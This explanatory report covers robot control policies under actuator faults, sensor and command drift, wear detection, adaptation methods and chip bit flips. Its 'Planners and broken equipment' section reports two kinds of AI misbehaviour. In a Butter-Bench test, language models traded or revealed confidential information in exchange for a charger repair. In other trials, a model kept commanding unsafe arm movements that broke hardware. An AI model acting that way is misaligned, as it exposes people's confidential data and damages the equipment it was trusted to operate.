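The likely reason is that random noise pushes the arm in different directions and partly cancels out, while a jammed joint pulls it off course consistently. When the researchers plotted how the robot's state changed from step to step, noisy commands and locked joints produced clearly different patterns. Training on faulty joints may not be enough either. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) found that a policy trained with randomly weakened joints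 did consistently worse than one that also received information about each joint's condition.

Another obvious remedy for a jammed joint is to calculate how the other joints should move to bring the gripper as close as possible to the policy's target position. Jo and colleagues tried this with a program that was given the identity of the faulty joint, which a real robot would have to work out. The average for π0.5 still fell slightly, to 46.8%. The program corrected each step separately, with no record of earlier steps. Each correction could leave a small error or bend the arm into an unusual posture, and over many steps these took the arm away from the movements in the training data.

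This doesn't rule out geometric methods. Khoshnazar and colleagues used one that shifted motion towards the joints that still responded. It raised success from 42% to 61% on a selection of tasks with joint 0, 4, 5 or 6 locked, but lowered it from 91% to 82% on a healthy arm.

### J-PARC

Jo and colleagues built J-PARC, a corrector that leaves the VLA unchanged and adjusts its commands before they reach the arm. A small network uses the joints' movement over the last six steps to infer whether one is faulty, and which. A larger network combines this with the recent history and the VLA's next eight actions, then adds a correction to each action. The correction changes only the direction and distance the gripper travels, not its rotation, because correcting rotation as well could force the arm into needless changes of posture.

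To train J-PARC, the researchers ran each task from the same starting point with a healthy arm and with a locked joint. As long as the hand stayed within 2 centimetres of the healthy arm's path, the correct adjustment was zero. Beyond that, it redirected the hand towards the next point on that path.

J-PARC raised the average success rate with a locked joint from 48.4% to 55.2% for π0.5 and from 42.3% to 46.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. It helped most where the locked joint left the arm some freedom of movement. For π0.5, success rose from 38% to 56% with joint 2 locked and from 57% to 72% with joint 0 locked. Success stayed at 0% with joint 1 locked and at about 5% with joint 3 locked. The training had excluded faults in those two joints because they often made the task nearly impossible or the arm unstable. J-PARC also raised success under friction by four to five percentage points, although it had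 trained only on locked joints, and it did not worsen performance on a healthy arm.

Identifying the faulty joint accounted for only part of the gain. On the five joints used in training, a version of J-PARC without the fault information or the history raised the average from 67% to 71%, while the full version reached 76%. The method also has to learn from a fault-free recording of each task, which is a burden for a robot that people expect to do new things.

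The researchers then tried a real arm, a Trossen WidowX AI, which had to pick up a bowl and put it down elsewhere. With joint 4 or joint 5 locked, π0.5 failed every time, while J-PARC succeeded in most trials. In simulation, locking those joints had hurt performance the least. The WidowX has only six joints, so it has no spare one to make up for a loss, and its joint numbers don't correspond to the Panda's. Even so, the result suggests that the 85% and 87% in the table shouldn't be treated as safe margins for another robot. The real test covered only one task, and the researchers didn't lock most of the other joints because doing so made the task nearly impossible or could have damaged the arm.

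### Changes to the cameras, commands and sensors

A robot's setup can also drift when all its joints are healthy. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed 11 properties of the robot, one at a time. Four concern the cameras, including where they are mounted. The others are the direction and size of commanded movements, the rate of commands, errors in the arm's reported position, the position of the base, the height of the table and the size of the gripper pads. Each change had five levels of severity, and nine models made 881,500 attempts in total.

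Average success across the eight models tested on all the tasks fell from 93% without any change to 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. At the middle level, moving the fixed camera reduced success the most. Shifting it 20 degrees around the workspace and changing its distance cut success to 45%. Making every commanded movement 20% too large or too small cut success only to 91%.

The next table shows how the models differed on six of the changes. Each figure is an average over all five levels.

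| Model | No change | Fixed camera moved | Wrist camera moved | Commands rotated | Commands scaled | Command rate changed | Noisy position report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 74% | 67% | 75% | 93% | 85% | 97% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97% | 77% | 88% | 78% | 88% | 42% | 97% |
| OFT-Plus | 97% | 79% | 72% | 66% | 91% | 65% | 97% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 59% | 73% | 67% | 91% | 66% | 96% |
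| π0 | 92% | 58% | 70% | 65% | 88% | 78% | 91% |
| X-VLA | 98% | 30% | 82% | 97% | 97% | 56% | 93% |
| MolmoAct | 85% | 22% | 76% | 51% | 76% | 50% | 85% |
| NORA | 84% | 12% | 84% | 46% | 77% | 60% | 84% |

OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered scenes and camera views. That training raised its score from 59% to 79% when the fixed camera was moved, but made almost no difference when commands came out rotated or scaled. Training on altered images evidently doesn't prepare a model for faults that appear only in the arm's motion.

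The best model overall, π0.5, did worst when the wrist camera moved. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) found a similar weakness on a real WidowX. π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten normal trials and in nine of ten with the scene camera blacked out, but in none when the wrist camera went black or froze.

X-VLA's performance barely dropped when its commands were rotated. It specifies where the hand should end up, while the other models specify how far to move from the current position. If a rotated command sends the hand slightly to one side, X-VLA's next command still specifies the same destination, so the remaining error shrinks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Cui and colleagues note that X-VLA also differs in its training data and chunk length. Specifying a destination might also help against friction, but neither joint-fault study included a model that does this.

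Rotation matches a stiff joint more closely than scaling does, because when one joint lags behind the rest, the hand moves in the wrong direction as well as too little. Simulation may well also make scaling errors look too harmless. Even at the highest level, where movements were 50% too large or too small, π0.5 succeeded in about 83% of simulated attempts, whereas a 50% increase in stiffness stopped the real arm completely in Lee and colleagues' test. The two changes are not identical, however, and the real arm's policy had learned its task from only 50 demonstrations.

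Changing the command rate shows how closely a policy's commands depend on the arm's normal response. In one example from Cui and colleagues, at the usual 20 commands a second, the arm completed only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrived. At 5 commands a second it had time to complete about 64%, so the same requests made it overshoot. OpenVLA-OFT kept only a tenth of its normal success at that rate, but four-fifths when it received new images at the usual interval. Checking the scene often also helps with other faults. *SEAR* (2026) describes control programs, written by an AI model, that locate the object again before each movement. They scored 94% without faults and 66% with LIBERO-RIG's faults. They could correct for many of these faults if the camera stayed in place.

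Errors in the arm's reported position had almost no effect on most models, which apparently locate the arm by sight. MolmoAct and NORA don't use the reported position at all. This result could easily mislead a robot's owner, because the simulated controller still had the true position. When Cui and colleagues fed errors of about 2 centimetres to the controller instead of the model, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47% of attempts on one group of tasks, compared with 96% when only the model received them. A faulty encoder on a real arm would usually give the wrong position to both the model and the controller.

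### Impossible task or failed policy

A policy can score low because the fault has made the task impossible. To check for this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the commands adjusted to cancel the fault. For faults that rotated commands by up to 25 degrees or scaled them by up to 50%, these replays succeeded almost as often as on an unchanged robot. The tasks were therefore still possible, and the models had failed to adapt.

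The researchers wrote a controller for changes in the command rate, base position and table height. It followed the demonstrated path while constantly checking the arm's true position. The controller could not solve 30 of the conditions, but at least one of the tested models did reasonably well on 29 of those, and several models occasionally succeeded on the last one. The researchers counted every condition, because leaving out those 30 would have made the models look more robust than they were.

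In 5% of the attempts with camera changes, at least one important object was essentially never visible to the altered camera. These hidden objects don't explain the worst results. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% after the fixed camera moved, although every important object remained in view.

Delay was the most destructive fault in the early tests. Carrying out commands 400 milliseconds late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. The scores exclude delay because a program that waits for the arm to settle before requesting new actions removes the problem without any change to the model. This works in LIBERO because the objects stay still while the arm settles.

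A mistake in the software around the model can also cause a low score. Cui and colleagues discarded an early run in which X-VLA scored between 1% and 57% because they had converted its commands into the wrong form. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) warns that a laboratory can download a released model, run it on a task it was trained for and see it fail almost every time, because of either the test software or the hardware.

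### Wear on real robots

Both simulation studies introduce one fault at a time and keep it constant throughout an attempt. Real wear develops over months and usually affects several parts at once. Neither study simulates backlash or a cable that loses contact only in certain poses. LIBERO-RIG shrinks the gripper pads, which had little effect on replayed demonstrations, but it doesn't make them smoother, as wear might. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their levels, even the mildest, match the drift of real robots.

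Combined faults can be much worse than single ones. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) simulated motors weakened by heat, high current and low voltage. GR00T-N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, lifted a block in 93% of attempts under moderate heat alone, 61% with high current added and 16% with all three. OpenVLA still succeeded in 95% of attempts with all three, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Sagar and Senanayake chose the strength of each effect rather than measuring it on a particular robot.

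A real SO-101, a cheap five-jointed arm, lifted an object in all 20 trials when cool, in 15 with a hot shoulder and in 14 with a hot shoulder and wrist. The joints cool when the robot rests, so a policy might fail in the afternoon and work again the next morning.

The best-documented case of lasting wear was accidental. According to Sagar and Senanayake, OpenVLA-OFT's developers saw a two-armed robot's success rate drop sharply between training and a new test weeks later, and attributed the drop to wear in a few joints. *CLIFT* also warns that hardware wear can change a task's difficulty between evaluations. If two models are given the same test on the same robot a month apart, joint wear may account for part of the difference in their scores.

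## How a robot can detect damage and adapt to it

Comparing a robot's sensor readings with those expected from a healthy robot can often locate wear sooner than tracking its success rate. By the time an operator notices a falling success rate, the robot has already dropped things, and the rate doesn't show which joint is at fault.

### Residuals and alarms

Engineers call the difference between the two a residual:

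r = measured value − predicted value

The prediction comes from a model of the healthy robot, either a set of equations or a neural network trained on recordings from when the robot was new. Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the residual fluctuates even when nothing is wrong. Engineers therefore set an alarm to trigger when the residual exceeds a threshold, commonly three times its standard deviation in healthy operation (3σ).

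Suppose the kitchen arm's elbow is slowly raising a cup. It needs 12 newton-metres of torque to overcome gravity and 5 to overcome friction, and the motor delivers 10 newton-metres at the joint for every ampere of current, so the model predicts a current of 1.7 amperes. If σ is 0.1 amperes, the threshold is 0.3 amperes. When friction rises to 9 newton-metres, the motor draws 2.1 amperes, so the residual is 0.4 amperes and the alarm goes off.

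A smaller rise in friction is harder to detect. With friction at 7 newton-metres, the residual averages 0.2 amperes, and only about one reading in six crosses the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but even 3σ gives too many false alarms on single readings. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a healthy joint with 1,000 readings a second would trigger almost three false alarms a second. Averaging reduces both missed faults and false alarms. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.01 amperes, so a shift of 0.2 amperes is easy to detect. Averaging delays detection by a tenth of a second, which is harmless when the fault is wear but may be too long when the arm has hit someone.

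The robot can't identify the cause from the residual alone. An extra half-kilogram in the cup, 40 centimetres from the elbow, also adds about 0.2 amperes. To tell extra weight from extra friction, the robot can lower the arm again. Friction opposes the motion, while weight still pulls down, so on the way down extra friction makes the current 0.2 amperes lower than predicted, and extra weight makes it 0.2 amperes higher. Cold grease also raises friction, so a technician should compare tests made at similar temperatures. An attacker can also produce a residual by falsifying a sensor reading.

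### Estimating remaining life

Predictive maintenance uses such measurements to estimate how long a part will last, so that a technician can replace it shortly before it fails. Current reveals friction, temperature reveals wasted energy, and vibration can reveal damage inside a bearing. If a flake breaks off the bearing's fixed outer ring, each ball strikes the pit as it rolls past. The frequency of these impacts is

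f = (n/2) × s × (1 − d/D)

where n is the number of balls, s the shaft's turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres travel. (This version is for a bearing whose load is purely radial.) With ten balls, 1,000 turns a minute and d/D of 0.2, the impacts come about 67 times a second. A peak at that frequency points to the outer ring. The method works best at a steady speed, which robot joints rarely have, so a robot would need to run a fixed test movement from time to time.

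Estimating a part's remaining life from a measurement also requires knowing the level at which the part fails. Suppose an elbow motor now draws 0.7 amperes to overcome friction, and this rises by 0.01 amperes a week. If elbows of this type seize at 1.0 ampere, this one has 30 weeks left. If the limit could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 amperes, it could have between 10 and 50 weeks left. Accelerating wear would shorten all of these estimates. Only records of elbows that have failed can narrow the range.

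New robots lack those records. Their long-lived joints haven't had time to wear out, and a technician who replaces a joint early never learns how long it would have lasted. Redesigns also make old records less useful. When Figure left the forearm circuit board out of its next humanoid, its data on that board's failures became mostly useless for predicting failures in the new forearm.

Hands may be the best place to start because they fail quickly. A warehouse with 100 hands that last two months each would have about 600 failures a year, enough to learn which changes in current or tendon slack come before a break.

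### Robots that relearn to walk

Instead of waiting for a technician, a robot can work out for itself how its body has been damaged. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes an early example, a four-legged robot that moved, compared the result with the predictions of several candidate models of its body, and kept the models that fitted best. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot updated its model and used it to find a new way to walk.

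The robot chose its test movements carefully so that it needed only a few. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier methods could need hundreds of thousands of movements. That many would be too risky for a planetary rover, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in Nature in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues had a damaged six-legged robot find a gait that still worked, without diagnosing the damage. They argued that self-monitoring sensors are expensive and that engineers can't foresee every kind of damage.

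Before any damage occurred, a simulation of the intact robot tested millions of gaits and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map. Each gait had 36 settings, but the map arranged the gaits by only six numbers, the share of time that each leg spent on the ground. When the real robot slowed down, it chose the gait with the most promising combination of predicted speed and uncertainty, tried it and measured its speed. It then revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. For example, if a gait that relied on the middle left leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg fell too. The robot stopped searching once a tested gait exceeded 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

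The table compares the median speeds of the gaits it found with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg cut to half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

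With a damaged leg, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's summary gives the adaptation time as under two minutes, but the slowest 5% of searches took at least 134 seconds. Without the map, a search through all 36 settings found no gait that worked. The same method let an eight-jointed arm drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than 30 seconds.

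Trial and error is fairly safe for a small walking robot on a flat floor, but an arm holding a cup of hot tea could spill it while testing different movements. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) partly addressed this problem with robots that learned while carrying on with their task, took obstacles into account and didn't need anyone to return them to a starting point. But the trials were still real movements by a damaged robot.

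### Estimating each joint's strength

Several methods from 2026 instead estimate what has changed and adjust the robot's commands. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* gives each joint a health value h between 0 and 1:

executed command = h × intended command

Each joint has a value h, the fraction of the policy's command that it delivers, so a joint with h = 0.6 delivers 60%. During training, the simulator weakens joints at random by multiplying the policy's commands by h. A network called HealthNet estimates h for every joint from the last ten steps of commands and observations, and its estimates are corrected against the true values, which are available in simulation. The policy receives the estimates along with its usual observations and learns by trial and error to rely more on the stronger joints. After training, the true values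 are no longer available, and the policy has only HealthNet's estimates of h.

The tests used simulated walking robots and a Panda arm, with up to four of the arm's seven joints weakened. The arm's success rate rose from 12.2% to 27.4% at stacking cubes, from 59.6% to 72.6% at opening drawers, and from 40.6% to 46.5% at picking up household objects. Knowing which joint was weak helped, since a version that received only a single health value for the whole robot reached 82% of the full method's performance across the benchmark.

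These are real gains, but the arm still failed to stack the cubes in almost three-quarters of attempts. In about 18% of the arm's fault conditions, the method did no better than an ordinary policy. The largest figure in the paper, a 928% improvement for the two-legged robot Cassie, compares a score of 40.5 with one of 3.9, so it mostly reflects how badly the ordinary policy did. The study used no real robots. Its faults stayed the same within each attempt unless the researchers introduced one partway through. A simple multiplier also can't represent backlash or a joint that sticks before it moves.

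### Correcting for heat, current and voltage

Retraining a large VLA for every kind of damage would be costly, so other methods, such as J-PARC, leave the policy unchanged and edit its commands. Simulating hot, overloaded motors led Sagar and Senanayake to develop another such method, TeAR. It reads each joint's temperature, motor current and supply voltage, which many robots already record, and can scale each command or add a small offset to it.

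Sagar and Senanayake trained TeAR by taking commands from successful demonstrations and estimating what the robot would have to send if its motors were weaker. For example, if heat left a motor with 80% of its capacity, the target would be the original command divided by 0.8. When all the readings are in their normal range, TeAR's gate passes the policy's commands through unchanged, so TeAR can't make a healthy, cool robot perform worse.

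In simulation, TeAR raised average success under stress for all 18 combinations of policy and task. In the best case, GR00T-N1.5's success at lifting a block under combined moderate heat, high current and low voltage rose from 16% to 92%. Success fell under some individual conditions, and one policy's success at stacking blocks under low voltage dropped from 11% to 1%.

Those tests mostly used the same assumed relation between temperature and strength as the training. When the researchers changed the relation, TeAR raised average success only from 25.6% to 31.8%, while dividing each command by the assumed capacity gave 30.6%. The confidence intervals for both comparisons included zero, so there is only weak evidence that TeAR works on motors unlike those it was trained for.

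On the real SO-101 arm, TeAR raised the number of successes in 20 trials only from 15 to 17 with a hot shoulder, and from 14 to 17 with a hot shoulder and wrist. TeAR can also miss wear. A gear with worn teeth may leave temperature, current and voltage normal, so the gate stays closed and the arm gets no help.

### Test movements before a task

A robot can also measure its response directly before it starts work. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, have the arm make a 30-step test movement, which would take 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual 20 commands a second. It pushes the hand in one direction for two steps and in the opposite direction for the next two, then does the same for the remaining directions and rotations. Their method, PEA, fits the result to a simple model:

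motion = k × g × (command from δ steps ago) + β

Here k is the normal motion per unit of command, g is the gain (1 on a healthy arm), δ is the delay and β is a steady drift, such as the pull of an unknown weight. The test movement separates g, δ and β. A lower gain makes the arm move less on each push, and a delay makes it move later. Since the commands add up to zero, an arm without drift should end up about where it started. If it ends up more than 3σ from its usual finishing point, PEA treats the difference as drift. This is a residual with a threshold, which PEA uses to correct the arm instead of sounding an alarm.

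PEA then divides each command by g and adds an offset to counter the drift. To handle delays, it pauses after each chunk so that the next image shows where the arm ended up. On one group of LIBERO tasks with changed stiffness, extra load or delay, these corrections raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a model built on a video generator, from 61.0% to 89.7%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT from 63.5% to 89.0%. In a separate comparison, the error in g was 1.8% when the test movements went in one direction at a time, against 13% to 15% when movements of the same length mixed directions.

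An incomplete diagnosis can be worse than none. With a delay of one or two steps, Cosmos Policy still succeeded in at least 92% of attempts without any correction. Correction by a version of PEA that estimated only the gain cut this to 0%. It treated late pushes as pushes in the wrong direction, so it could reverse the robot's commands. Even the full estimate lowered success in one case, from 79% to 62% on another group of tasks when the fault was a softer controller.

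Liu and colleagues also tried their own version of SPACE, the method Lee and colleagues used to transfer a policy between two real Franka arms. Their version needed 500 calibration steps, reached 71.8% compared with 89.7% for PEA, and cut success on a healthy arm from 98% to 74%. Lee and colleagues got much better results on their own hardware, so these results may reflect the reimplementation more than SPACE itself.

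The real-world evidence for PEA is thin. With a 200-gram weight on an AgileX PiPER arm, π0.5 placed a cube correctly in four of ten trials without PEA and eight of ten with it. A gap that large could easily be chance (p = 0.17). A more basic problem for worn robots is that PEA treats each direction of the hand's movement separately, but one stiff joint often sends the hand off to the side, an error PEA's model doesn't cover. PEA seems better suited to a new controller or a heavier tool than to a single failing joint.

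### Planners and broken equipment

None of these methods covers the decision to stop work, use the other arm or ask for help. In a robot with a language-model planner, the planner may have to make that decision. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, tested how well language models handle such practical matters. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine with a tray and no arms, and its job was to deliver butter around an office. The model read maps and camera images, exchanged messages with people and chose actions such as driving to a point or docking.

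Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Three people who controlled the robot through the same tools averaged 95%. None of the models detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved from the place marked on the map. Detecting this is a basic case of checking an expectation against what the camera shows.

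The best-known episode happened during development, when the battery was low and the charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, responded sensibly at first. It reported a docking timeout and a battery at 19%, suggested checking the dock's power supply, and recommended that someone step in. But it kept receiving the same instruction to dock. After about 20 attempts, it was producing pages of jokes and mock error messages, including one that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", and later a musical about docking.

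Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but produced nothing close to the earlier monologue. The episode is weak evidence of how today's models behave, but it still shows a design flaw. The earlier model had diagnosed the problem well enough at the start, but its request for help brought none. Limiting retries and then alerting a person would have been more useful than a 25th attempt.

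The episode also prompted a test in which the researchers made models believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, though it may not have understood that the document on the screen was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but said exactly where the laptop was.

Newer models have done much better on physical tasks, although on different robots and tests. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) let nine models control a real two-armed robot by choosing where each gripper should go next. The six tasks allowed at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, earned average scores of 45% to 48%, with credit for partial progress. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026.

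The arms sagged slightly under their own weight, so the grippers missed the positions the models had sent them to by a little. All the models had trouble with this, but the stronger ones detected the error and compensated for it. A gripper holding the thin wall of a bowl also gave the same reading as an empty one. The stronger models lifted the bowl to check whether they had it, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding. The five stronger models each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and none of the four weaker ones succeeded in more than 25%.

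The VLAs with stiff joints mostly lacked this kind of adaptation, which needed no training on the faulty arm. But sag is a mild and steady error, and a hardware fault ended the attempt. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models in simulation with altered lighting, camera positions and starting poses, and with blocked or noisy cameras. Bad images lowered scores the most, by 77 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models received a summary of how far each movement differed from the one requested, which could help them notice a weak joint, but the tests included no faulty joints.

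A planner can also cause the damage. Leet and colleagues describe tests of GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms that another team stopped after 33 trials because the model kept commanding unsafe movements that broke hardware. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) lists unintended collisions among the main weaknesses of such models. Letting a language model experiment with a damaged arm may therefore make the damage worse.

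### Hidden wear and extra load

Adaptation can hide a worsening part from an operator who watches only the success rate, until shortly before the robot fails. Suppose a movement needs a command of 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1. If the arm's response falls to 80% of normal, a corrector sends 0.75, and at 60% it sends 1.0. The arm still reaches its target, so the success rate barely changes. At 50% the movement would need 1.2, which exceeds the limit, so the arm starts to fall short.

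Wear can also fail to trigger the alarm if the model keeps relearning. If the robot updates its prediction every day to match the latest readings, friction can double over a year without producing a large residual. The remedy is to keep a fixed record of how the robot behaved when it was new and to log the corrections. If PEA's estimate of a gain falls from 1.0 in January to 0.7 in June, the drop is a useful warning, even if every task in between succeeded.

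The other objection is that shifting work to healthy joints wears them out sooner. By the bearing formula, a joint that carries 20% more load lasts only 58% as long, and its motor produces about 44% more heat when it holds that load. But a weak joint with 500 hours left lasts about 980 hours if it carries 20% less load, while a healthy joint with 10,000 hours left drops to about 5,800 if it carries 20% more. The next breakdown comes later, but the second joint needs repair sooner, which is often worthwhile if the owner knows about it.

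Neither effect shows up in the results of these adaptation studies. They measured success, speed or reward over short trials, and none reports running robots until their parts wore out. A direct test would run identical machines with and without adaptation until something broke, and record the warnings and the age of each part. This could take years for an arm joint, but might take only a couple of months for a robot hand in constant use.

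## Errors in the robot's computer

A robot with working joints and clear cameras can still move wrongly if a number in its computer is wrong. Computers store numbers as binary digits, or bits. A bit flip changes a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, either by accident or through an attack.

A bit flip probably made a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitch downwards on 30 October 2025. The plane was cruising on autopilot when its nose dropped for four or five seconds, according to a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, as AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports from the US investigation. Nobody observed the flip, so Airbus had to find the cause by elimination. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre,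 describes how Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. Airbus ruled out everything except a particle hitting a flight-control computer, then recalled about 6,000 aircraft. It blamed intense solar radiation, but no burst of solar particles was under way that day, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely.

### How chips go wrong

A particle can release enough charge inside a chip to flip a stored bit. At ground level, most of these particles are neutrons from the atmosphere, according to *Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering* (2026). The particle usually does no lasting damage, and the bit works normally once the software writes a new value to it.

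Manufacturing defects and ageing can cause permanent faults. For example, a connection inside the chip may stick at 0, so some calculations that use it come out wrong every time.

Other errors occur when a chip reads a result before it is ready. A chip calculates in steps set by a clock, and each result has to pass through a chain of transistors before the next tick. *DRIFT* (2026) explains that a lower supply voltage makes this take longer, while a faster clock leaves less time for it, so either can cause these errors. Heat and ageing can also slow the transistors, so a chip that was reliable when new may start making errors on a hot day several years later.

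The computer in a robot often shares a battery with the motors, and the voltage can dip when several motors start at once. *AFarePart* (2025) lists voltage dips and electromagnetic interference among the causes of bit errors in low-power chips. An attacker with physical access can produce similar errors by disturbing the power supply or the clock. Feng and colleagues warn that a disturbed clock could also put the robot's sensors out of sync. A VLA might then combine an old camera image with new joint angles.

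### Crashes and silent errors

Hardware faults don't always affect the result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry scheme with four outcomes. In the first, the fault leaves the output unchanged. In the second, the hardware corrects the error. In the third, the hardware detects an error it can't correct, which typically stops the program. In the fourth, called a silent error, the program delivers a wrong result and the hardware reports nothing.

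In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues aimed a proton beam at a small computer that was classifying pictures, and saw both crashes and silent errors. The computer stopped classifying seven times, and recovery took anything from restarting the program to switching the power off and on. Twice it kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the test pictures showed a bird.

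Those 39 answers arrived at the normal rate, one every 23 or 24 milliseconds. The system log and power readings showed nothing unusual. A memory test had also found no problem, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload of the chip's configuration and the model. A VLA with a similar error might keep sending the same chunk of actions on time, whatever its cameras showed.

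The beam delivered about 43 billion protons per square centimetre while the researchers were monitoring the computer's work. At sea level, roughly 13 high-energy neutrons cross a square centimetre each hour, so natural radiation would take more than 300,000 years to deliver the same number of particles. If protons and neutrons are about equally harmful, one such computer would have a crash or a silent error about every 40,000 years, and a fleet of 100,000 would have two or three a year. A VLA needs a bigger chip and much more memory, so its error rate would be higher. Even so, radiation is probably a minor risk for any single robot on the ground.

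Defective and ageing chips may be a bigger problem. *Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering* cites two industry studies in which large computer fleets produced silent errors far more often than classical models predict. Tung and colleagues note that silent errors caused 1.4% of unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 graphics chips. A robot has only a few such chips, but it also has less equipment for checking them.

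### What one flipped bit does

The effect of a flip depends mainly on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A 32-bit float stores 0.5 with a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the value becomes 2^127. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds only 2^−24.

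Many robots store their model's weights (the numbers set during training) as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. In this format the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101).

| Stored number | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
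| 5 (8-bit integer) | Lowest bit | 4 |
| 5 (8-bit integer) | Second-highest bit | 69 |
| 5 (8-bit integer) | Sign bit | −123 |

If a model stores its weights as 8-bit integers, it multiplies each integer by a scale to get the actual weight, so one flipped bit can't change a weight by more than 128 times its scale. A flipped exponent bit in a floating-point number can make the number so large that it overwhelms everything else in the calculation.

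Suppose the kitchen arm's VLA computes its shoulder command by multiplying each of thousands of inputs by a weight and adding the products. The command ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means a turn of 0.05 radians. The correct sum is 0.10, which turns the shoulder 0.005 radians and moves the hand, 70 centimetres from the shoulder, forward by 3.5 millimetres.

One of the weights is stored as 5 with a scale of 0.002, so its value is 0.01. A flipped sign bit changes that value to −0.246. If the weight's input is 2, the sum falls by 0.512 to −0.412. The shoulder's target is then about 0.021 radians in the wrong direction, and the joint controller moves the hand back by 14 millimetres.

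Flipping the lowest bit of the same weight would shorten the forward movement by only 0.14 millimetres. If the input were zero, neither flip would affect the movement. This is why most flips have no noticeable effect, while a few in certain places ruin the movement.

A command of −0.412 is within the normal range, so a range check would not catch it. The bad weight also stays in memory until something overwrites it. The next camera image shows the hand too far back, but the policy computes its correction with the same bad weight.

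Real faults can change more than a single bit. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics chip and examined about 600 million wrong values from silent errors. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" values, which software can easily detect. About 51% were zeros, and the other 48% looked like ordinary numbers. Among those, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value by a single bit.

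The effect of a zero in a policy's output depends on what kind of command the policy outputs. If it outputs movements relative to the current position, a zero keeps the joint still, but if it outputs joint angles, a zero could send the joint across its range.

### CREATE

Engineers sometimes accept errors to save power. A chip's power use falls roughly with the square of its voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31% but causes more timing errors. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many errors a robot's models can tolerate and how to protect the models at low voltage.

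The researchers' main test used JARVIS-1, an AI agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner has 7.9 billion weights and plans jobs such as making a stone pickaxe. A controller with 61 million weights then chooses each action. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of the models' calculations and repeated each test at least 100 times. They assumed that error-correcting memory kept the stored data intact.

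The planner's success rate collapsed when about 2 bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller tolerated errors up to about 1 bit in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times higher. A bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions, but the controller can often recover because it observes the scene again at every step.

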